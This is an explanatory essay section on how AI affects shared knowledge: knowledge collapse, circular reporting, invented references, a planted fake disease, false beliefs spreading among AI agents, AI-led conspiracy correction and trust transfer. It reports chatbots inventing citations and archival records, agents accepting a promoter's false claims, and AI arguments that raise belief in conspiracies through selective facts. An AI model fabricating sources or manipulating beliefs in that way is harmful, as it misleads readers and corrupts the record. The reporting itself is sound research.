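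The model measures shared knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's uncertainty. Suppose the precision is 2 and people's effort adds 2 in each period, raising it to 4, which is a variance of 0.25. Changes in the world then add 0.25 to the variance, making it 0.5 and bringing the precision back to 2. If AI leads people to contribute half as much, the precision gradually falls to about 1.56.

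Shared knowledge may keep falling, because advice about a case and the effort of understanding it are both less useful to someone who knows little about the disease. People then make less effort, which reduces shared knowledge further. Whether the decline sustains itself depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value of this elasticity is 4.

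The threshold is 4 because of how effort responds when shared knowledge is already scarce. Halving that knowledge cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people's actual effort falls only to a half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking towards zero. If the elasticity is above 4 and the AI's advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge disappears whatever its starting level, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse.

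Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured this elasticity. They expect it to be low for doctors, lawyers and engineers, who have licenses, reputations and legal liability to protect, and higher where nobody monitors the work. If effort barely responds to AI, the collapse does not happen. This is a good objection, but even with an elasticity below 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock of shared knowledge in the model, and beyond a certain accuracy it leaves people worse off in the long run.

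Kallel and El Louadi also question the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, pointing to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to allow for this possibility, and in the extension, knowledge supplied by AI keeps the shared stock above zero. They defend the original assumption for fields where verification is slow or costly, unlike in games, algorithm search and formal proofs. The model is therefore most relevant to fields like medicine and economics.

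Robbins, another critic, notes in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is identical and that generations do not overlap. She argues that including an older generation would change the stability results.

The evidence that AI is eroding shared knowledge comes mostly from other fields. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. Programmers may have stopped sharing what they learned, or moved to private chats and company websites, which the study could not measure. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where reading and writing fell on topics that ChatGPT handles well.

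Other studies found gains for people who use AI. A 2025 study found that customer-support workers solved problems faster with an AI assistant, and that less experienced workers gained the most. If these workers spend the saved time on harder problems and share what they learn, AI could increase shared knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no study has yet observed the whole cycle of erosion across a society. Researchers could test one of their predictions from the model, that AI advice should eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing.

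Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that regulators could limit the accuracy of AI advice, first withholding it entirely if shared knowledge has fallen too low. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that this is feasible, since no company wants to make its product worse and international agreement would be hard to reach. Both teams see more promise in pooling what people learn, which always raises welfare in the model. Pooling also increases statistical power. If ten hospitals each tested the heart drug on 1,350 patients and compared them with 1,350 others, each would have about a 14% chance of detecting the benefit. Combining their results would raise the chance to 80%.

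## Do AI-generated claims come back as independent evidence?

Pooling results from ten hospitals works because each hospital treats different patients. If nine hospitals only reprinted the first one's result, pooling would add nothing, but a reader who saw ten reports might not realize it. This is circular reporting, in which a claim appears to have several independent sources but they all trace back to one. AI systems make circular reporting easy because they restate claims in new words, and many people who reuse their answers do not mention that they came from an AI.

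### How a joke acquired a source

Circular reporting is older than chatbots. In July 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to add that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up and gave no source. The New Yorker described in 2014 what happened next:

1. Other websites repeated the name.
2. It appeared in British newspapers and in a book from the University of Chicago.
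3. The Wikipedia article came to cite a 2010 story in the Telegraph, a British newspaper, as evidence for the name.

This is citogenesis, a word the cartoonist Randall Munroe coined in 2011 for when a publication repeats an unsourced claim and is then cited as its source. Wikipedia's rules forbid citing Wikipedia itself or sites that copy it, but they didn't help here because the newspaper story did not look like a copy.

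People could trace the name to Breves because Wikipedia keeps a dated public record of every edit. Chatbot conversations are usually private, so if a chatbot had invented the name while helping a journalist, the newspaper story would be the earliest public trace and would look like an original source.

### Three reports with one origin

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much error this mistake can cause. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A reporter who investigates such claims prints 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. A printed report is then four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 4), so the reader should multiply her odds by 4.

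If two more reporters investigate separately and print the claim, she should multiply her odds by 4 for each of them, or by 64 in all, counting the first report. If they copy the first report, they would print the claim whether or not it was true, so their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her odds.

| How the second and third reports arose | Combined likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability that the claim is true |
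|---|---|---|---|
| Both reporters investigated | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| Each was equally likely to copy or investigate | 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Both reporters copied | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |

In the middle row, a reporter who copies half the time prints the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false, a ratio of 1.5. A reader who sees three reports usually can't tell which row applies. Copied wording used to be a useful clue, but a language model can produce three versions of one report with almost no shared phrasing. A reader who counts those versions as independent makes the same mistake as the users in Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, who double count their own beliefs.

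### Return through training and search

Outsiders can rarely trace a false statement from a web page through a model's training into its answers. Retrieval is easier to observe because chatbots often list the pages they used.

One such page may come from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of AI-generated articles that Elon Musk launched in October 2025. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* reports that in January 2026 the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, more than a dozen questions. Its answers cited Grokipedia nine times, on subjects including Iran's political structures and the British historian Richard Evans. Gizmodo got similar citations.

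The test was small, and an answer can cite a Grokipedia article without repeating an error. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia only on more obscure topics, not on those where the site was known to promote misleading information. But users are least likely to notice errors on obscure topics. Much of Grokipedia appears to be adapted from Wikipedia, so an answer that cites both may rely on a single source. OpenAI told the Guardian that its model draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints", but that helps only if the sources do not share an origin.

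Few people seem to read Grokipedia directly. Its US traffic fell from 460,000 visits on one day in October to about 30,000 a day within weeks. But its articles can influence people through ChatGPT even if they have never visited the site.

### AI text in Wikipedia

Wikipedia matters more because so many people and AI systems rely on it. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two AI detectors on newly created articles, with each detector set to flag 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles, so at least about 4% were probably AI-generated. They flagged smaller shares of new articles in German, French and Italian.

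Those figures do not show whether the text was wrong. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports an accuracy check by the nonprofit, which trains new Wikipedia editors, many of them students. Wiki Education ran a detector on the 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022, and the detector flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month of 2025 comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

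Citations to nonexistent sources were expected, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds contained sentences that cited a real, relevant source that did not include the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

A false citation of this kind has the same effect as citogenesis, but in one step, because the claim comes with a respectable source attached. A reader who confirms that the source exists will trust the claim more, and software that checks only for existence will rate it as more reliable. However, the staff did not check a matching set of human-written articles, so their figures don't show how much worse the AI text was. A claim may also be true even if the cited source doesn't support it.

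### References to papers that do not exist

In scholarship, the most evidence is on invented references, because researchers can check whether a cited paper exists. Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, led an audit, published in the Lancet in May 2026, of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers citing a nonexistent paper rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

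Topaz began the audit after nearly publishing a false reference himself. He told the Chinese reporter Lin Zichen (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every citation, because he knew chatbots invent them. A journal editor still found a false one that the chatbot had added.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in four collections of papers. Some real references never match a database, because of typing errors or obscure journals, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched titles had risen above its level before chatbots, rather than classifying each reference. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August 2025, invented references made up 0.27% of all references in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical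 papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, a collection of social science and law preprints (papers posted before peer review).

Both audits show a steep rise beginning in mid-2024, but their estimates of its size differ. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* gives the Lancet team's rate for late 2025 as 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, or a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' figure for the same archive. The Lancet team counted only references that its system individually identified as fabricated, and it probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would be too high if anything besides AI had made references harder to match since 2022. However, they found more invented references in papers and fields with stronger signs of AI-assisted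 writing, which links the problem to AI.

Even experts in language models publish invented references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

An invented reference can look real once other papers cite it. Google Scholar, a search engine for research, lists some works only because they appear in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that match no real publication. A careful author who searches for the invented title will find an entry, and perhaps several papers that cite it.

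Even the researchers' own test could count copies as independent reports. It accepts a reference as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited the same title, so a title invented by a chatbot could pass if three authors accepted it and cited it in their papers.

### A disease that someone invented

One falsehood is unusually easy to trace because researchers planted it. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how the team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024. They left obvious clues that the disease was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgments thank colleagues at the Starship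 Enterprise, and at least one preprint states that the whole paper is made up.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. The first blog post was weeks old, so the chatbots probably found it by searching the web rather than through training. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, but others had only described discolored eyelids.

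The condition then reached a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 real patients with dark circles under their eyes and called bixonimania "an emerging form" of periorbital melanosis. They also found that patients with severe dark circles spent about 6.6 hours a day on screens, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. Someone who learned of bixonimania from this paper could easily have taken those figures as evidence for it.

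Banchhor and colleagues may have learned of bixonimania from a chatbot or from an ordinary search, so the case does not prove that the error reached the journal through AI. But within nine months, a made-up claim appeared as fact in both a chatbot's answers and a journal article, and neither added any evidence for it.

In another case, AI wrote the original text. Retraction Watch's *Withdrawn AI-written preprint on millipedes resurfaces, causing alarm* (2023) describes a manuscript that cited papers by Enghoff, a millipede specialist. He noticed it only because a website emailed him that someone had cited his work, and he found that some of the papers did not exist. The preprint server withdrew the manuscript, but it later resurfaced.

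### False claims among AI agents

AI systems can also pass claims to one another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, using 540 false claims about invented things, such as nonexistent products. In the main experiment, one AI agent promoted a claim to five "honest" agents, which had not been told to favor it. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a simulated web, read messages from its neighbors, gave its view and updated its memory. The promoter published a new article each round, and so did any honest agent that accepted the claim.

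When the researchers asked a model about the claims directly, it accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them, depending on the model. After ten rounds, between 33.7% and 96.0% of the honest agents accepted them. GPT-5.5 averaged 50.4% and Claude Opus 5 averaged 39.9%. Each search returned three pages, and by the third round the promoter had written enough articles to fill all three, so an agent could see three reports that all came from one source.

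Honest agents running on the study's four Qwen models accepted claims somewhat less often in more rigorous fields, accepting 98.1% of commercial claims and 72.4% of mathematical ones. But they had no proof checker or other external way to test claims, and the simulated web initially had no pages contradicting them. Accepting a claim about an unfamiliar product because several articles support it is understandable. It is harder to justify the same models' acceptance of 82.4% of the claims that the researchers had designed to be impossible.

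Acceptance also stayed high when the honest agents could not publish, so the promoter's own articles and messages were enough to spread the claims. The experiment provides little evidence that the honest agents' articles increased acceptance.

Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation of a similar case on the real web, in which paid services published many articles promoting a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice.

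### What interrupts the circle

An automated search for each title could catch many invented references before publication, but few institutions seem to do this reliably. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv, a large preprint server, get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

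False alarms are a drawback of automatic checks for invented references. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of real references, about a third of papers with 39 references would have at least one false alarm. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and could confirm only 30 as invented. Penalties may make authors more careful. According to The Decoder, arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for unchecked AI output, including invented references.

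Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer, because someone has to read the source. Wiki Education now runs a detector on its participants' edits almost as they make them, sends them warnings, and asks instructors to find each fact in its source before AI-written text can return. It had projected from earlier trends that about 25% of participants would add AI text to live articles in the second half of 2025, but only 5% did. The program's effect is uncertain because the 25% is only a projection. English Wikipedia has also adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles, but applying it depends on editors agreeing about particular cases. When Wiki Education staff proposed deleting several articles that AI had entirely made up, other editors removed the proposals.

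Corrections work better when they reach people who aren't looking for them. Yu and colleagues compared several remedies in their network of agents:

| Remedy | When it began | Honest agents who accepted the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 84.4% |
| Labels marking the original web pages as official | At the start | 83.4% |
| Reminder to think independently | At the start | 79.7% |
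| Articles refuting the claim | After the promoter stopped | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every agent | After the promoter stopped | 27.8% |

A journal's retraction notice is more like the refuting articles, because people who read the claim in other papers may never see the notice. The direct correction also requires someone who already knows the claim is false and can reach everyone who heard it.

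Provenance records, which document where information came from, address the double counting itself. After Huang and colleagues trained small models on where reports came from, the models largely stopped counting relayed reports as new evidence. For images, the C2PA standard lets software attach a signed record of how a file was made. But someone who retypes a chatbot's claim on a web page leaves no such record unless they say where they got it.

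### How long errors survive

The false name for the coati lasted on Wikipedia for about six years. The preprint server withdrew the second bixonimania preprint after 23 months, three days after Nature described the experiment, and a withdrawal notice now replaces the text (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024, *Bixonimania*). The journal that published Banchhor and colleagues' paper retracted it after 16 months. Several chatbots began giving correct answers after the Nature article, so the publicity seems to have affected their answers sooner than the clues in the preprints did.

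When the Lancet team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers with invented references, some of which dated from 2023. Topaz says that other papers still cite them. Among the AI agents, stopping the promoter halfway through had almost no effect, and acceptance five rounds later was within 0.8 percentage points of its earlier level.

A 2016 study by Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec found that editors caught most hoax articles on Wikipedia soon after they appeared, but a few lasted a long time and attracted many links from other sites. Editors check new articles as they arrive, while a false detail in an old article gets less attention.

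All these durations come from errors that someone eventually found, so they probably understate how long a typical error lasts. The Lancet team could search four databases for a missing title, but no database search would catch a local history page that wrongly dates the corn exchange fire to 1871.

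## What can check claims about history and the meaning of texts?

Some claims about history can be checked against outside evidence. For example, a newspaper from 1874 can show that the corn exchange did not burn in 1871. How far evidence can check a claim depends on whether the claim is about a particular fact, a cause or the meaning of a text.

### Three claims about one charge

On October 25, 1854, during the Crimean War, a British cavalry brigade charged down a valley at a line of Russian guns and suffered heavy losses. Lord Raglan, the British commander, had intended a different attack. From a hill, he believed he saw Russian troops about to remove guns they had captured that morning, and he sent the cavalry a written order to stop them. The officers in the valley could not see those guns. Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, said that when he asked which guns the order meant, Captain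 Louis Nolan, who had delivered it, pointed down the valley. Nolan died in the first minutes of the charge. Within weeks, Alfred Tennyson published a poem about it.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular fact | The order told the cavalry to stop the enemy "carrying away the guns" | The sheet of paper, which survives | Very little |
| Cause | The brigade attacked the wrong guns because Nolan pointed at them | Survivors' accounts and the view from the valley | Whether Lucan would have attacked them anyway |
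| Interpretation | Tennyson's poem condemns the charge | The poem, its drafts and early reviews | Which of these should decide |

The evidence about what caused the Charge of the Light Brigade fits several accounts. Raglan's order was vague, Lucan could have questioned it further, and Nolan may have pointed the wrong way. Perhaps the charge would not have happened without all three. Lucan also had a reason to blame Nolan, who had died in the charge and could not reply.

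### Records and physical tests

An old document is a good external check because its text stays the same however often people repeat a different claim. But its author may have been mistaken, and two newspapers that printed the same telegram provide only one independent report.

Physical tests can catch some forgeries. Radiocarbon dating measures carbon-14, which living things absorb until they die. Half of what remains then decays every 5,730 years, so a parchment from 1434 should have about 93% of its original carbon-14 left today. Measuring that share to within 0.3% would date the animal's death to within about 25 years, before adjusting for past changes in the atmosphere. That could distinguish a medieval parchment from a modern one, but not one made in 1871 from one made in 1874.

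The test also dates the parchment rather than the writing. The Vinland Map, which shows part of the North American coast, is on 15th-century parchment, but its ink contains a titanium compound that manufacturers began using in the 1920s. Yale University, which owns the map, declared it a forgery in 2021.

Searching for a document can take far longer than running a program. The archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross include more than 36 million index cards from the Second World War alone. Archivists search paper, microfiche and microfilm at several sites in Geneva, and the organization limits the number of requests it accepts about prisoners of war and detainees.

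### Requests for records that do not exist

AI is adding to this work. The ICRC's *Important notice* warns that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole online platforms. Its claim that chatbots cannot report that no information exists is too strong, since models sometimes decline to answer.

In *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Vergano reports the Library of Virginia's estimate that ChatGPT writes 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some of these questions cite unique documents that do not exist. Sarah Falls, who leads the library's work with researchers, says such documents are much harder to rule out than published works. A published article should be recorded in many libraries and databases, but a letter may be in a single uncatalogued box.

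Suppose half of the references that people bring from chatbots are real. If a search finds 90% of real records, a failed search lowers the chance that the record exists from 50% to 9%. If much of the collection has no catalogue and a search finds 40% of real records, the chance falls only to about 38%. The library plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and to limit the time its staff spend on verification. Invented references can therefore make it harder to get a real archival check.

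A failed search for a record can also seem suspicious. The ICRC felt the need to say that a missing record does not mean it is withholding information.

### How well AI answers historical questions

The best-known test of AI on history is HiST-LLM, from 2024. It draws on Seshat, a database that *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) says has 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that seven models scored between 33.6% and 46% on the test's multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%. A model that knew 28% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 46%.

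Those models are now old. *Lost in Historical Time* (2026) gave eight newer ones Poland's school-leaving history exam, including its open-ended questions. They scored close to full marks, although they still took sources out of context and placed events in the wrong period. Specialist questions remain harder. *Can LLMs Act as Historians* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions about China's imperial examinations, and even the best struggled.

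The tests are not directly comparable, because a school exam covers events that thousands of books describe, while Seshat includes societies that few people have studied. A model's high score on the exam is therefore little evidence that it can correctly date the fire that destroyed a provincial corn exchange.

The answer key for a treaty's date is usually based on a document, while the key for an essay about why a reform failed records what the examiners consider a good answer. Gao and colleagues wrote 10,891 grading criteria, about 27 per question, but no rubric can reveal a mistake shared by the people who wrote it.

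### Correcting false beliefs about well-documented events

AI can correct historical falsehoods when the record is clear. The main evidence comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each theory in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then discussed the theory with the model, which tried to refute it over three rounds, while the control group discussed a neutral topic. Everyone then rated the theory again.

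Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. Follow-ups with people from the first experiment after ten days and two months found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the AI's messages as true and one as misleading.

The psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that many participants still believed their theory. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale. All the participants were paid volunteers, and committed believers may never choose to talk to such a chatbot.

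Later studies found the same effect with other models and topics. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment and varied the AI's instructions. Belief fell by 10.9 points from its starting level with the usual instructions, but by only 3.8 when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) included people who doubted the historical evidence for the Holocaust. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team, tested theories about Covid-19. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination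 of the activist Charlie Kirk, when people knew little about either gunman.

| Theories discussed | Fall in belief compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Participants' own choice, 2024 | 16.8 and 12.3 points |
| Participants' own choice, 2026 | 13.1 points |
| Antisemitic theories | 13.1 points |
| Covid-19 theories | 7.9 points |
| Attempted assassination of Trump | 7.0 points |
| Assassination of Kirk | 7.5 points |

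The smaller effects for recent events are only weak evidence that AI corrects errors better when the record is clear. More was known about Kirk's killer than about Trump's attacker, yet the two effects were almost the same. The record on Covid-19 is also extensive. In that study, belief fell by 13.8 points when participants thought they were talking to a person, so their attitude to AI explains part of the difference.

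The correction may also fade. In Rabb and colleagues' study, about 49% of the effect remained after a month. People who had talked to the AI mostly kept their lower ratings, but the control group's ratings fell too.

None of this required the participants to look at a record. They relied on the AI, and the record mattered because what the AI told them was mostly accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* found that an AI can also raise belief in a theory, among people who were unsure about it. Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, arguing for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against one lowered it by 11.0.

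Accurate statements could still mislead people. In the same experiment, in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI's arguments for a theory raised belief in it by 5.1 points. The AI could select suggestive facts and leave out the context. Someone who checked every date and document it mentioned might find no mistake and still accept a false account of why the event happened.

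### Testing causes without hindsight

Ideally, researchers would work out what a causal account predicts before they see the evidence. An ordinary model's training data may already include the outcome, as in backtests of forecasts, so some researchers train models only on texts written before a chosen date.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from English texts published between 1700 and 1913. To check the cutoff, they measured how improbable several models rated descriptions of 2,344 dated events. Models trained only on old texts rated events after their cutoffs as less probable than earlier ones, while a modern model's ratings varied little with the date of the event.

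The cutoff is hard to enforce because scanned books contain modern library stamps, catalogue entries and editors' notes. Luo and colleagues report that another model, with a 1930 cutoff, could name the US president of 1936. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trains models on Polish texts from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff.

These models can be tested directly on particular facts in their training texts, but their evidence about causes is indirect. A historian might argue that Europeans expected a great war in 1913 and that this expectation helped to cause it. A model trained on text up to 1913 could help test the first claim by showing whether its texts made such a war seem likely. But almost 98% of Luo and colleagues' training text came from one collection of library books, most of them from the 19th century, so the model may reveal little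 about what ministers expected in 1913. Even a perfect record of their expectations would not show what those expectations caused.

Researchers could also hold back some documents and test which account best predicts them. Suppose 60% of letters from men near Nolan would mention him pointing the wrong way if he did, and 20% would mention it because of rumor if he did not. One letter that mentions it would then triple the odds that he did. More such letters would raise the odds further, unless their writers were all repeating the same rumor.

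This test can favor one causal account over another only if the two predict different documents. If Lucan would have attacked the same guns whether or not Nolan pointed at them, the letters could describe the gesture correctly without identifying the cause of the attack. No document records what Lucan would have done if Nolan had pointed elsewhere.

### What would make an interpretation right

Tennyson's "The Charge of the Light Brigade" praises the soldiers' obedience but includes the line "Some one had blunder'd". Tennyson removed it from a version he published in 1855, then restored it. A critic might take the removal as evidence that he did not want to blame the commanders, and the restoration as evidence that he did.

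More evidence would help, but critics also disagree about what makes a reading correct. Some hold that a poem means what its author intended, in which case a newly found letter from Tennyson might settle the question. Others look to what its first readers would have understood, which reviews from 1854 could help establish. Still others prefer the reading that makes the best sense of the whole poem, even if neither Tennyson nor his readers thought of it. A letter cannot show which of these standards is correct, and moral disputes can have the same difficulty.

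Interpretations can still be wrong. The claim that the poem describes a sea battle would fail by all three standards, and anyone who argues that nobody in the poem made a mistake has to explain the line about the blunder. A model trained on old texts could also help show how people used a word in 1854, but not whether that usage should outweigh a modern reader's response.

An AI system trained to match examiners' answers would learn the readings and standards those examiners prefer. If most students then got the same reading from a chatbot, their essays could make it more common in later training data, as in Druck and Smith's simulations, where varied answers became nearly identical. The poem and its drafts would still support other readings, but students who had never seen those readings would have little reason to look for them.

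## Does trust earned on checkable questions carry over to others?

A student may trust a chatbot's reading of Tennyson because it has fixed her code many times. This is trust transfer, which means relying on an AI system in one field because of how it performed in another. A user's trust may be reasonable where she can test an AI's answers, but she may then extend it to answers she can't test, without noticing that the check is missing.

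### From one task to the next

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, then gave 240 American adults what looked like one AI assistant for three tasks. They scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning a one-day trip, and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten items per task, with the tasks in random order. For each item, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right.

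People's trust in the AI carried over from one task to the next. If someone's belief in the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, her starting belief in the next was 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the analysis. Temperament could explain part of this link, since people who generally trust automation started every task with higher expectations. But when the researchers left people's earlier beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting belief. Temperament can't explain that, because the order of the tasks was random.

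People also learned slowly within each task. The researchers asked how much one right or wrong answer would change each person's belief, and used this to calculate how far the belief should move under Bayes' rule. Beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half that far.

Suppose two programmers use the same assistant for different kinds of code. One comes to believe it is right 90% of the time, and the other 50%. Both then ask it about employment law, where it is right half the time. If 30% of the difference carries over, their starting beliefs about its legal answers will be 12 points apart, say 72% and 60%. The table shows how their beliefs would change on average if each starting belief counted for as much as ten observed answers.

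| Stage | First programmer | Second programmer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First legal question | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| After ten marked answers, full Bayesian updating | 61% | 55% | 6 points |
| After ten marked answers, updating half as fast | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| After any number of unmarked answers | 72% | 60% | 12 points |

Full Bayesian updating would reduce the gap to one point after 110 marked answers, while updating half as fast would take nearly 1,500. If no answers were marked, the assistant's record would not reduce the gap. The last row is an extrapolation, because everyone in the experiment saw the right answer after every item. Biswas and colleagues leave tasks without verifiable answers to future research. People might become more cautious when they know they will get no feedback, or they might take the AI's fluency as a sign that it is doing well.

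A 12-point gap would also change behavior only modestly. People in the experiment were more likely to hand an item to the AI if they thought the AI was accurate, but based on the reported estimates, 12 points would raise that chance from 50% to about 55%.

### Distrust and changing impressions

Distrust can also carry over. Biswas and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Benjamin Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. In a 2025 study by Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AIs in general, but they generalized less from one person's behavior to other people. A crash or a wrong sum is easy to notice, so failures in checkable fields could make people distrust AI in fields where it is reliable.

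When a question has no clear right answer, people's impressions of a system can also change while its performance stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, ran three experiments with systems that were right 80% of the time in every round. In the first, 107 people reviewed a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs, which can be checked objectively, and their estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the third. In the other two, 238 people reviewed a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Which words matter most is partly a matter of opinion, and people thought this system became more accurate over time, whether or not they gave it feedback.

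Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remembered the obvious errors in the first experiment, while in the others they came to accept the system's way of reasoning. The second explanation would matter for belief loops, since the AI would be changing the standard people used to judge it. But the experiments did not isolate the effect of subjectivity. The text system also explained its choices, which the face system did not, and whether a passage came from a history book was an objective question.

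### Trying to check the answer

People may be able to limit how far their trust carries over by doing their own research. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers in Britain, using 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw answers from GPT-4 and learned that these were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

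The model was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants chose the right answer 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, so they would have done as well by accepting all of the model's answers. Their confidence in the model's answers rose after the research, though it rose less for wrong answers. Many said that finding nothing against an answer made them surer of it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

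A search that finds no error should raise confidence a little. If 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of wrong answers and cast no doubt on right ones, finding no error should raise a 75% belief to 81%. But average confidence in wrong answers should fall, because some searches expose the error. It rose instead, so the research either rarely exposed errors or had little influence when it did.

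The questions were difficult for people without training, and experts might have done better. But most users also lack training when they ask about law or medicine.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier study in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. They suggest that people may have answered the general-knowledge questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy improves scores without anyone catching the model's mistakes.

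When people can check only some of an AI's answers, the record they see can be misleading, even within one subject. Suppose a user asks 100 questions about a subject and knows enough to check 40 of them. The AI gets 38 of those right but only 36 of the other 60, because the questions she can check are mostly on common topics. She has seen it succeed 95% of the time, but it is right only 60% of the time on the questions where she depends on it.

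### Whether the AI's skill carries over

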